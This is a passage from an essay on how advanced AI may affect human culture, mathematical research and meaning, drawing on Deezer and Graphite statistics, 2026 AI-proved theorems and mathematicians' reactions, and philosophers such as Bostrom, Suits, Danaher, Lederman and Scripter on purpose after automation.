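A separate worry is that machines could leave people far less time to learn what to distrust. Societies took decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games, but machines might be able to test thousands of variants of a slogan or a conspiracy theory in an afternoon. This could do damage even if every system aimed only to please its human audience, since people can like things that are bad for them.

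Kulveit and colleagues admit that the limit on harm was always loose. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries without bringing down the communities that practised it. Losing the limit therefore matters most at the extremes. The paper's example of a milder outcome is the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and a wider reach than ever, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could likewise stay lively but have little influence on what happens.

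People can still shape culture as its audience, since a song has no influence if nobody plays it, and anyone can close an app. People also steer culture deliberately through schools, criticism and rules about what platforms may show, which Kulveit and colleagues count as a real source of protection.

The reply is convincing as long as machines only make things. It is weaker once they also select what people see, because people need some knowledge of the alternatives to refuse what they are offered. Opting out can also become difficult. Kulveit and colleagues imagine parts of culture that people can enter only through an AI system, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with a court. And if machines have formed the audience's taste, the audience's choices are no longer an independent check. In his interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud feared that people would be competing culturally with "much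 more interesting, powerful, charismatic beings". In that case, people might freely choose less and less of what other people make.

### Uploads and listening

Counts of machine-made work can mislead, because most uploaded work finds no audience. The French streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it received about 50,000 fully machine-made tracks a day, or 34 percent of new music delivered. Those tracks drew only about 0.5 percent of plays, and Deezer judged that up to 70 percent of these were fraudulent, played by bots to collect royalties. At that rate, real listeners playing machine-made tracks accounted for roughly 0.15 percent of all plays.

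Text shows a similar gap. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language web articles and reported in October 2025 that machine-written articles had become as common as human-written ones about a year earlier, and had stayed near half of the total since. In a companion study, people had written 86 percent of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. These figures are rough because detectors make mistakes and many articles mix human and machine writing. Images are even harder to count because most never enter a catalogue that anyone checks.

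In late 2025, selection still filtered out most machine-made work. Deezer leaves fully machine-made tracks out of its recommendations, so its low figure reflects company policy as well as listeners' taste. Another service could choose to recommend them. The shares have probably risen since.

### Blind tests and labels

Listeners could not filter out machine-made music by ear. In 2025, Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos played three tracks to each of 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97 percent failed to tell the machine-made tracks from the human ones.

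Readers' preference between human and machine prose depends on how the model is trained. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors, then showed the unlabelled passages to 159 readers. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. When the models were further trained on an author's complete works, the same experts preferred the machine passages. The odds ratio was then about 8 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.9 for quality of writing, where 1 would mean no preference. These were short excerpts, and holding a reader's attention through a whole novel is harder.

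In sixteen experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, with about 27,000 people in all, readers rated creative writing about 6 percent lower on average when they believed that AI had written it. That difference seems too small to keep many human writers in work if a machine's story costs almost nothing. Ratings also may not predict what people will buy, and the human writer's advantage disappears wherever readers can't trust labels that say who wrote a text.

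### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, someone normally proves a theorem, colleagues check it and decide whether it is interesting, and years of talks and simplification turn it into a page in a textbook. Mathematics is the first field in which all three steps have come under strain at once, and mathematicians have argued about it in public.

In July 2026 many mathematicians still expected to stay ahead of AI. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, reports interviews with more than twenty mathematicians at the field's main congress, in Philadelphia. Many used AI to search for unfamiliar techniques. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, expected people to supply theories and ideas while AI filled in technical details, and expected mathematicians to redefine what counted as a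 detail as AI improved. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal at the same congress and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, thought AI would very soon be far better than professional mathematicians at their current work.

That autumn's results supported Tsimerman's view on solving problems. In September OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, nearly all by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The reported results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers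 can solve even approximately, and an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the model Claude, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 250,000 pages long, and mathematicians will need a long time to check it.

Machines now also do part of the selecting. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, can settle whether a theorem is true without anyone reading the argument. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes The Economist's count of 127 October papers that included code for this kind of check. A week later, Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* put the number of formalised results at 300. OpenAI has withdrawn or amended several of the results that were not formalised.

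People still have to decide which results deserve attention and explain them, but there are far too many papers. A mathematician who read one of the 722 every week would take about fourteen years to finish. The papers are also hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who looked up the solution to a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

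David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, argues in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* that the field will have to give more credit for what the Fields medallist Terence Tao calls digestion. This means absorbing a proof, simplifying it and connecting it to what people already know. Machines may soon do this work too. Manderscheid calls AI's mathematical writing "quite primitive", but ChatGPT could not do basic arithmetic in 2022, and a system that can find a proof may soon be able to explain it well. Even then, people would have to read the explanation to understand the theorem.

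### What happens to the students

Doctoral students learn research by solving problems that are new but not too hard, and AI now solves such problems quickly. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on Navier–Stokes himself, said that the October release had wiped out some young mathematicians' whole research programmes. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Tsimerman had already stopped supervising graduate students whose work was not on AI.

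Three early-career researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), surveyed their peers anonymously at almost 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. The 268 respondents were mostly graduate students, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. About 70 percent said they had become less likely since mid-July to continue in mathematics, and 9 percent said more likely. The Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak reports that 76.5 percent felt less desire to wrestle with hard problems, and that the same share would not be happy if AI solved the one they had spent months or years on. Worried students may have been more inclined to respond than calm ones, and people who feel less likely to stay may still stay. But the two figures from Aaj Tak describe a loss of motivation that has already happened.

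Mathematicians have also begun to share less. The Week reports that some no longer list open conjectures at the end of their papers, for fear that bots will collect them, and that others publish too early so that AI does not solve their problems first. Both habits weaken the third step, since young researchers often find their first problem at the end of someone else's paper.

Departments are looking for other ways to train people. Twenty-four mathematicians met at Harvard on September 17 and 18 to draw up recommendations for doctoral programmes, according to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026). Manderscheid reports that many colleagues want a doctorate to test whether a student can understand a solution and explain it to others. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Bumiller reports that Tao and others want oral defences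 of the thesis to be more searching. An oral exam is a sensible test, because a student can't pass by handing in a proof that a machine wrote.

Better exams do not create jobs, however. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich suppose that AI surpasses people at essentially every technical task in mathematics, and argue that human expertise might still be valuable. Kontorovich expects people to still be paid for it, but that depends on funders. Two people Understanding AI interviewed pointed to a White House report that used AI in mathematics as a case study to argue for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions.

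### Results or understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,000 people signed it within a week. The medallists argue that solving problems was always a stand-in for the real goal of conceptual understanding. The stand-in used to be reliable because nobody could solve a famous problem without a new idea, which other mathematicians then studied. A company that wants a high score can now get the solution without anyone gaining the insight. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

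The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but did not sign. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who want to understand so that they can solve problems. Gowers, who counts himself among the latter, did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong.

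Gowers accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are both 6. He noticed that repeating this process with fourth powers leads to a constant 24, and that a similar rule holds for every power. This did not prove the theorem. But when a teacher explained years later how such sequences behave, he understood them far better than he otherwise would have, a benefit he would have missed if he had asked a machine for the proof as a child.

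Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. He argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have always shifted. Mathematicians came to accept proofs done partly by computer, and the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. This is a fair point about individuals, but people wrote the classification, so somebody once understood each part and could explain it to a student. That may never have been true of some of the October papers.

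The Hindustan Times article raises the suspicion that mathematicians are defending their own jobs, and adds that humanity is hardly worse off for knowing more. Part of the medallists' case still holds, because understanding has practical uses. Manderscheid's example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to understand several fields and ask the right question, and Manderscheid doubts that current AI could have done that alone.

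If later systems can ask such questions and apply the answers, that practical argument will no longer hold, and the remaining argument will be that people want to understand things. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Benjamin Collas, 2026) already emphasizes this, calling theorems the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product. That is a good reason for people to go on doing mathematics but a weaker one for machines to stop, since a person can still work through a theorem that a machine has already proved, even if they wanted to prove it first.

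The quarrel is also about who decides what the field works on, and for now that depends more on companies than on machines. OpenAI chose the problems, the date and which results to publish. It took on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems including Navier–Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had said that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, as TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports. Tao shared the statement.

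### Chess, Go and the users of a theorem

Chess is the usual reassuring example. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet more people play chess than ever, Nautilus reports, and Chess.com has passed 150 million members. Grandmasters train with chess programs and then play one another without them. Nautilus also gives the example of the marathon, where nobody thinks less of the winner because a car is ten times faster.

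Go also survived, but Lee Sedol, one of its greatest players, retired in November 2019, aged 36. He had lost four games out of five to DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016, and he told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there would be an entity that could not be defeated. Lee had been trying to be the best, and that was no longer possible. People who play casually with friends or family lost nothing to AlphaGo, so the number of players can grow while the game means less to some of those at the top. A researcher who hopes to settle a famous question is more like Lee than like a casual player.

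The comparison between chess and mathematics fails because people outside mathematics use its results. Chess fans pay to watch two people struggle, and the moves have no use outside the game. An engineer who designs scanners needs a theorem to be true and may not care who proved it. Governments and universities fund mathematics partly for such users, so human mathematicians could lose much of their funding even if the public admired them as much as it admires grandmasters.

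Cheating is also harder to police in mathematics than in chess. Tournament officials can take away a player's phone for an afternoon, but nobody can supervise a mathematician who thinks about a problem for two years. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, suggests in *Requiem for a Field?* (2026) that the field may come to resemble chess in which everyone uses a program and not everyone admits it. Chess players can also start a new game each time, while a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. Students could keep re-proving old results, but that is closer to practising than to playing in a tournament.

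Most of culture lies somewhere between chess, where people care who is playing, and theorems, where they care mainly about the result. The same kind of work can fall on either side. Hardly anyone minds who translated a washing machine manual, but some readers of a novel care whose voice they are hearing. Who sings a song matters to the singer's fans, and matters less to people who hear it in a supermarket.

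## What reasons to act remain when effort is not needed

A singer whose recordings no longer sell still has a reason to sing, because much of the point of singing is the singing itself. Nobody would fill in a tax return that arrived complete and correct, because people do it only for the result. Most activities are done partly for their own sake and partly for their results, so in a post-instrumental world they would lose some of their point but not all of it.

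### The redundancy argument

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it brings about something else that one wants or that is good. Bostrom's worry about deep redundancy, in which effort becomes pointless even outside paid work, concerns reasons of this kind. It comes to four steps:

1. Much of what people do gets its point from what it brings about.
2. Machines could bring those things about at least as well, without any human effort.
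3. If a result will come about just as well without a person's effort, wanting the result gives that person no reason to make the effort.
4. So activities that people do only for their results would lose their point.

Step 3 is ordinary good sense. Nobody carries a letter across town to a friend who has already read the same words in an email. But whether the step applies depends on how one describes the result. If the friend wanted a visit, neither the email nor any machine could provide it. The argument has no force when what somebody wants from an activity includes a person's own part in it.

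Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, would reject the first step. Chapman holds that meaning is only in what people are doing now, and that those who look for it in future results overlook what they already have. Chapman expects little of it to disappear if AI goes well, since most people find their work tedious and mainly enjoy their coworkers' company. This view fits a walk or a good dinner better than it fits nursing. A nurse changing a dressing may be wholly absorbed in the task, but the task is to help a wound heal. If the wound would heal just as well untouched, the nurse is no longer helping it heal, so even the present activity is different.

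### Exercise, learning and children

The reasons for exercising are fairly easy to separate. Running makes people fit, but Bostrom's overnight robots would do that better. Someone who has always hated running would then stop and lose nothing, while someone who enjoys the rhythm or the company of a running club would keep going. Another runner may want to finish a marathon and to have earned it by training. Robots can't supply that, because a runner they made fit overnight would not have trained. But this wish might fade once training was no longer the usual way to get fit, much as few people now take pride in adding up long columns of figures by hand.

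Learning would keep its practical point for longer because it is so hard to automate. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom explains what it would take to put a language directly into someone's head. A machine would have to read the state of perhaps trillions of synapses, the connections between brain cells, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out which synapses to change, and change them, so that the new knowledge fitted in without damaging old memories or altering the person's character too much. Bostrom considers this a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, the best ways to learn are traditional ones such as reading, talking and thinking.

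Once the technique worked, students would lose the pleasure of finding things out, such as working out a hard Greek sentence on their own. Bostrom suggests that people might ration their discoveries by deliberately saving some questions for later. That would preserve the pleasure, but a person who avoids an available answer in order to have something to look for is playing a game.

Raising a child is much harder to divide. Bostrom's remark that parents might slightly harm a child by doing the job themselves applies to teaching, patience and good advice. But he told Bi that the relationship itself could survive. He imagined replacing a parent with an indistinguishable robot. The care might improve, but something of value would be lost because the child's bond was with a particular person who was no longer there. Parents therefore have a reason to stay that does not depend on how good they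 are at the job.

A relationship with a small child consists largely of baths, meals and bedtime stories. A parent who handed all of these to a better machine might have little relationship left. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, suggests that some of this care could rightly stay with people. A child's small daily needs are less serious than a mortal disease, and the good of looking after one another may be worth more than a slightly better bath time.

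### Pleasure and appreciation

Bostrom offers several answers to people who would find such a life empty. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges them by how strictly a person defines cheating.

The least demanding answer is pleasure. A machine could stimulate the brain directly (wireheading), and the result need not resemble a drug habit. The review's example is a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with the excitement Einstein felt at the first hints of relativity. The machine could also produce a sense that everything matters enormously, so nobody would have to feel bored or empty.

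The objection is that these feelings would be fake, since the person with Einstein's excitement has discovered nothing. This applies to a sense of triumph, which is about an achievement and is mistaken if there was none, but not to simple pleasures like a warm bath, which people can enjoy without having achieved anything. Yet even simple pleasure gives people little reason to act in a world where it comes without effort.

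A stricter person might spend the time appreciating art, science and nature. Bostrom imagines giving anyone the discernment of a great literary critic, or tastes far beyond those of any living human. Few people think a scholar who has spent forty years reading Shakespeare has wasted them, even though Shakespeare's work did not depend on that reading. According to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom wants a culture that values enjoyment and appreciation above usefulness, which would mean replacing the whole school curriculum.

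Appreciation starts to look contrived if people run out of new things to appreciate. Bostrom suggests that someone who might have read everything worth reading after a billion years could adjust their own standards of what is interesting, so as to notice ever finer differences, but this seems like redefining "interesting" to avoid the problem. His better reply is that some pleasures, such as tea, do not have to be new to be enjoyable. The 162,330th cup, on the drinker's two-hundredth birthday, may be as good as one from a century earlier. But some people want a life in which they can fail, and drinking tea does not give them that possibility.

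### Suits and the mountain

For these people Bostrom turns to sports and games, which supply what he calls artificial purpose: a goal that someone takes on for the sake of having something to strive for. The best-known account of how such goals work comes from the Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, finds four elements in every game, and they fit the case of someone climbing a mountain that a helicopter could reach:

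- The goal is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game. For the climber, it is being on the summit. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game.
- The means are the permitted ways of reaching it, such as walking, ropes and ice axes.
- The rules forbid more efficient ways. The climber may not fly.
- The attitude is a willingness to accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. The climber turns down the flight in order to climb, whatever the flight costs and however safe it is.

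Suits also defines playing a game more briefly, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A hiker who would gladly fly but cannot afford it is not playing, and neither is a rescuer who climbs because fog has grounded the helicopter. The rescuer would fly once the fog lifted, but a mountaineer would refuse the ride (New Statesman, 2019).

Suits illustrates the attitude with two men, Smith and Jones, who both set out from A to C. Smith wants to hear a concert at C. Somebody has mistaken him for a competitor in a race, and he cannot understand why a rule forbids him to take the quickest way, through B. Jones has no particular interest in being at C, but he wants to get there before Robinson without going through B. Jones would have no race without the rule that is only a nuisance to Smith.

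The redundancy argument fails for games because players want the activity itself. A machine that set a climber down on the summit would take away the climb, which was what the climber wanted. Suits answers the complaint that such purposes are made up by arguing that unnecessary obstacles bring out real abilities for which ordinary life has little or no use. People who love running rarely need to run, except to catch a bus, and a good golf swing has no use outside golf.

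Astral Codex Ten suggests that sport might not stay exciting if people understood everything about it. If scientists could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much they would lift each year, the medal would go to whichever of a few gifted people missed the fewest sessions. If athletes had artificial bodies, it might go to whoever bought the best one. Officials could require natural bodies, but they would have to decide what counted as natural. These problems are serious for champions and spectators but matter less to someone who wants to climb a particular mountain and never expected to be the best at it.

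Some climbers also want real danger. Bostrom briefly mentions zones without rescue machines. A climber who fell into a crevasse there might regret the choice and call for help, so someone would have to decide beforehand whether to rescue people who change their minds.

### A life made of games

In his dialogue *The Grasshopper*, Suits argued that a life of nothing but games would be the ideal. In the future he imagined, someone who wants a house only has to think of it, and machines build it. Anyone who still lays bricks does it by choice, which makes bricklaying a game too. Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) calls such activities games by default, as distinct from designed games like chess.

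The blog also discusses an objection from Christopher Yorke, who argues that nobody can say what these people would play. Suits rules out both harm and boredom. Yorke thinks the ban on harm excludes boxing and Diplomacy, a board game that players win by lying. He thinks the ban on boredom excludes games with a known winning strategy, games of pure luck, and even chess, since people with endless time would exhaust it. Danaher finds these standards too strict because perfect medicine would heal the boxers, Diplomacy players expect the lies, and people could move on whenever a game grew dull. A game that machines have solved can also remain a puzzle for people who cannot follow the solution.

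Danaher's interest in games comes from a problem he sees with automation. He thinks paid work is bad for most people and wants machines to take it over. But machines able to do that would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which are among the most satisfying things people do. Danaher considers two solutions, the cyborg utopia and the virtual utopia.

In the cyborg utopia, people merge with technology, perhaps through implants that improve memory or reasoning, so that they can keep up with machines and go on making discoveries. This would be contrived if the implant did all the thinking and its owner only seemed to be in control. The reply is that people whose own judgement improved the result would be making a real contribution, and would not need an artificial purpose. Danaher also worries that the technology might arrive too late or never. *In Defence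 of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) adds that success could pull people back into the working life that he wants them to escape.

In Danaher's virtual utopia, people stop trying to keep up with machines and leave production, research and the relief of suffering to them. They spend their time on family, friends and games, some played in computer-generated worlds and others in ordinary rooms and fields. Danaher considers making furniture by hand almost a game already, because factories can make tables more efficiently. He also adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game is trivial, meaning that winning it serves no larger purpose and the players know this.

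Danaher makes three arguments for a life of games. First, people flourish by patiently mastering a craft, and having to sell what they make tends to spoil that pursuit. Second, such a life would leave more room for free, creative action among other people, which the philosopher Hannah Arendt ranked above the repetitive labour of staying alive. Third, people who do not have to please an employer can live more by their own choices, even if they choose to be idle.

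The objection that games are contrived is more serious here than it is for a weekend hobby, because the games would make up most of a life. Danaher answers that players acquire real skills, make real friends and feel real frustration, though the game itself serves no larger purpose. He also argues that people could have a duty to withdraw from many kinds of work, just as they might have a duty to stop driving if automated cars proved safer. This is a good argument for stepping aside, but it does not show that life afterwards would be as good, since a doctor who is right to give up medicine may still have less to live for.

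### Other people's wishes

Some people want their efforts to make a difference to somebody, and a game does not guarantee that. Bostrom suggests that they could give one another purposes. In one version, which Astral Codex Ten finds gimmicky, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber now has someone to save from sadness, and the person who made the pledge has done a good deed by giving the climber a purpose.

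The sadness in this scheme exists only to give the climber something to do. A purpose is much less contrived if the other person would have had the wish anyway, as when a grandmother wants her own grandchild to translate an old family letter. Bostrom's examples in Cuthbertson include caring for someone you love and making a present by hand to express a feeling. Some jobs might survive for a similar reason. Bostrom told Bi that people may want a human priest, prostitute or politician even if a machine could do the job equally well. But nobody can count on being wanted in this way, and a person without close family or friends might rarely be.

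People with the strictest standards for purpose want one that nobody invented for their benefit and that nobody else could fulfil. Bostrom's best candidates are rituals and duties to the dead. A robot cannot fast on Yom Kippur for someone, or go to church for them at Easter. A grandmother may have hoped that her descendants would remember her, and only they can fulfil that hope. Promises work the same way. A friend who has promised to come to a wedding cannot keep that promise by sending a machine.

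An unbeliever who took up fasting to fill the time would be contriving a purpose as plainly as the person who threatens to be sad about Everest. Astral Codex Ten also discusses what would happen to religion if superintelligence could establish which one was true. If none were, the rituals would lose their basis, and if one were, worship might come to feel like a routine obligation. Promises are less open to the objection that their purpose is contrived. Someone who promised a dying friend to visit the grave each year did so for the friend's sake, and the promise still holds after intelligent machines arrive. Such duties are real, but they take up only an occasional afternoon.

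Astral Codex Ten adds that most present lives would also fail the strictest standards, since few people do anything that nobody else could have done. That is true, but bus drivers who could easily be replaced still do a job that somebody has to do, whereas in a post-instrumental world nobody would have to do it.

### Whether appreciating the good is enough

Even a life full of games, friends and kept promises might not be meaningful according to some theories. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Bostrom presents it, a meaningful life requires a positive orientation towards the good that actually produces value in the world. A doctor who cures patients meets this requirement, but someone who cares about health and cures nobody has only the orientation. Everyone in a post-instrumental world would be like the second person, because machines would produce the value without them.

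Bostrom replies by asking why being oriented toward the good is not enough. A person can be virtuous, and can love and appreciate what is good, without adding to it. Deep utopia would offer better opportunities for this than the present world does. Bostrom's own theory of meaning centers on a purpose that transcends the individual and encompasses much of a person's life. On this theory, too, people can have meaningful lives without producing anything good.

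Metz's position may leave more room for this reply than Bostrom's version suggests. In a summary in Morioka (2015), *Reconsidering Meaning in Life*, Metz writes that great meaning comes from using reason to engage positively with the basic conditions of human existence. These conditions, such as gravity, community or a person's character, explain much of the rest. People can engage with them by discovering or protecting them, but also by respecting or appreciating them, and appreciation, at least, would still be possible in utopia.

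Metz also cares about the pattern of a life, as Hasko von Kriegstein explains in the same collection, and this part of his view is less encouraging. In the film *Groundhog Day*, a man relives a single day until he has learned to fill it with worthwhile things. Repeating even that day until he died would make his life less meaningful than moving on would. Metz also finds more meaning in a life whose bad stretches lead to good ones, as when someone learns from a mistake. People who had enjoyed the same tea for two centuries and made no consequential mistakes might do badly by both measures.

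Matthew Hammerton, reviewing Bostrom, accepts that on at least one plausible theory people could have highly meaningful lives in utopia, but objects that Bostrom does not defend that theory against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that the pleasures of utopia might make up for any shortage of meaning. Hammerton argues that judging this requires a way to weigh different kinds of value against each other, which Bostrom does not provide.

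Whether utopia would be better than one's present life can depend on how one combines pleasure and meaning. Suppose that someone's present life scores 5 for pleasure and 5 for meaning, and that life in utopia would score 20 and 1. If one adds the scores, utopia comes out ahead, 21 to 10. If one multiplies them, on the view that each good is worth little without the other, utopia falls behind, 20 to 25. And if a life is worth choosing only when it scores at least 3 for meaning, utopia is not worth choosing, however pleasant it is. Metz treats happiness and meaning as distinct goods that each make a life more worth choosing, which sounds closer to adding them. Adding would suit Bostrom, but he would have to argue for that method.

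### Lederman on discovery, service and grief

Lederman attempts his own rough weighing, and he would have liked the pessimists to be right. In his 2025 essay, he describes fits of dread, about once a week since ChatGPT appeared, at the thought that everyone might lose their job. He tries to work out whether there is a good reason for the dread.

He starts with discovery, which he grew up seeing as one of life's great prizes. Discoveries can run out. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later and was devastated to see Amundsen's flag. Nobody can be first there again. If machines prove every theorem and find every cure before people do, nobody can live a life of discovery, and if discovery is valuable in its own right, that loss is permanent.

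Lederman concludes that discovery does not have this kind of value. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved thousands or perhaps millions of lives. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life any worse, because he relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien did not. Lederman infers that a discovery matters for what it brings about, whether that is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a practical problem.

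The example shows that being first matters little, but it shows less about the value of finding things out, because Fleming still makes the discovery himself, whereas a researcher in an automated world could look up the answer. Penicillin also did so much good that any other value in the case is hard to notice. Lederman himself thinks that some understanding is good in itself, even if someone or something else reached it first. He adds that people would still need to weigh arguments and make up their own minds.

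Lederman defines service as work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, and he holds that doing it makes the worker's own life go better. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the modern use of the word "robot", a factory manager promises to free everyone from labour, and his engineer answers that there was something good in service. Lederman agrees that the disappearance of service would be a real loss, but he denies that it would make life worse on balance.

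One of Lederman's arguments is that pessimists overlook how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who could not find a job that left him time for himself, wrote a post praising "lying flat", and the idea spread among overworked young people in China. Lederman also finds it somewhat narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. The young Marx held, by contrast, that people need such work to realise their nature, a view Lederman attributes to upbringing.

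The case of Luo Huazhang supports Lederman less than it seems to, because people also help one another at home and among friends, where there is no employer to resent, and deep redundancy would make much of that help unnecessary too. The point about heroism is stronger, since a nurse who wished for more illness would have forgotten that nursing is meant to help sick people.

Lederman believes that other goods would more than make up for the loss of service. These include the love of family and friends, art better than any that now exists, journeys to Mars, and freely chosen projects such as learning a piano piece. People would also have the task of forming their own character, which no machine can do for them. Like Bostrom, however, Lederman has no method for weighing these goods against the loss. One reader, Jason Polak, objected that most people could not find real meaning in goals that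 are no more than games. Lederman replied that academics are, if anything, worse than other people at building a life around hobbies, because they love their jobs so much.

Lederman explains the dread as grief. He compares it to what he saw in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live and where the local dialects are dying. The dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or seasoned and boiled again, from a time when chestnuts were an important food. Behind one village, every hundred yards of the walk up to the summer pastures has its own name, but young people now drive up too fast to name the places. The old people are sad about this, but Lederman never hears them wish to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. He argues that people can reasonably grieve for a way of life even if they think it is better on balance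 that it has gone.

He finds little consolation in the argument. He was trained to produce knowledge, and he would take little comfort in learning what machines had already found. He also fears that he would no longer feel part of humanity's great projects, because he might understand the machines' work no better than a cockroach understands his.

### Losses that nothing else makes up

In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (*AI & Society*), Scripter (2026) argues that a world can be better overall even though particular people in it have permanently lost something. Scripter is responding to Danaher, the economist Daniel Susskind and others who expect people without jobs to find at least as much meaning elsewhere. Susskind argues that work matters so much to people now because they spend most of their lives on it, in a society built around it. In a different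 society, they might find meaning in whatever else filled their days.

Scripter accepts this but draws the opposite lesson. If a person's history has tied their sense of purpose to work, the same history limits what else can give them purpose. Scripter calls meaning "thick" when it depends on commitments built up over years that a person cannot transfer at will. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote of "ground projects", undertakings so central to people that they give them a reason to go on living.

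If self-driving trucks replace a driver who has built a life around the road, the driver will have time for sport and music. Both are good sources of meaning, but the driver may lack the training to enjoy them or may not care about them. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. It is worse when the loss is sudden (a "meaning whack"), which leaves little time to adapt, or when a whole kind of activity ends (a "meaning wipe"), which leaves nothing similar to move to. A translator whose employer closes can look for another employer, but if the entire profession vanished within two years, the translator would suffer both a whack and a wipe.

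Scripter cites Lederman with approval, and they disagree less than one might expect. Scripter's argument covers only the transition, when some people have lost their work and many others still have theirs. Scripter allows that the damage might not arise in a world where nobody had worked for a long time, and Lederman likewise expects later generations to know how to live without work. But the happiness of those generations would not help the truck driver, so even if Lederman is right about the world as a whole, some people may never get back what they lost.

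The strength of this point depends on whether a loss that "cannot be offset" means that nothing else will ever be the same as what was lost, or that the person's life will be worse from then on. Scripter compares losing a career to bereavement, which supports only the first, milder claim. A widow who remarries has not replaced her first husband, yet her later years may be as good as the earlier ones. Scripter grants that people can form new projects, occasionally suddenly, and says only that the change is often slow and that some never complete it.

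How many people learned to care about something else would probably depend on their age and on the pace of the change. If translation declined over forty years, most of today's translators could work until they retired, and their children would choose other careers. If it disappeared in two years, a translator of fifty-five might have thirty years left in which to find something else to care about. Scripter doubts that a basic income could repair this kind of loss, and has some sympathy for proposals to slow the adoption of AI.

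## What happens to people who live without needed work

Many people already live without a job, so there is some evidence about whether people could live well once nobody needed their work. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom offers retirement and the end of child labour as counterexamples to the idea that having no job is a failure. On a New York Times podcast quoted in the Substack newsletter The AI Philosopher, he again pointed to young children, who play games, invent things and see their friends, and to retired people with enough money and perfect health, who travel, play golf and spend time with their grandchildren.

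The newsletter's objection is that children can play because adults work, and that retired people have already done their share. This is mainly a moral complaint, but it also shows why the comparison is hard to interpret. An unemployed man of forty may have as much free time as a child or a pensioner, but people expect him to have a job. Bostrom's retired people are also healthy and comfortably off. Life without a job clearly can go well, but this may depend on money, on having enough to do, or on other people's approval.

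People who lose a job usually lose income, activity and status together, so the most useful studies are of cases where only one of these changed much.

### Marienthal and the five functions of a job

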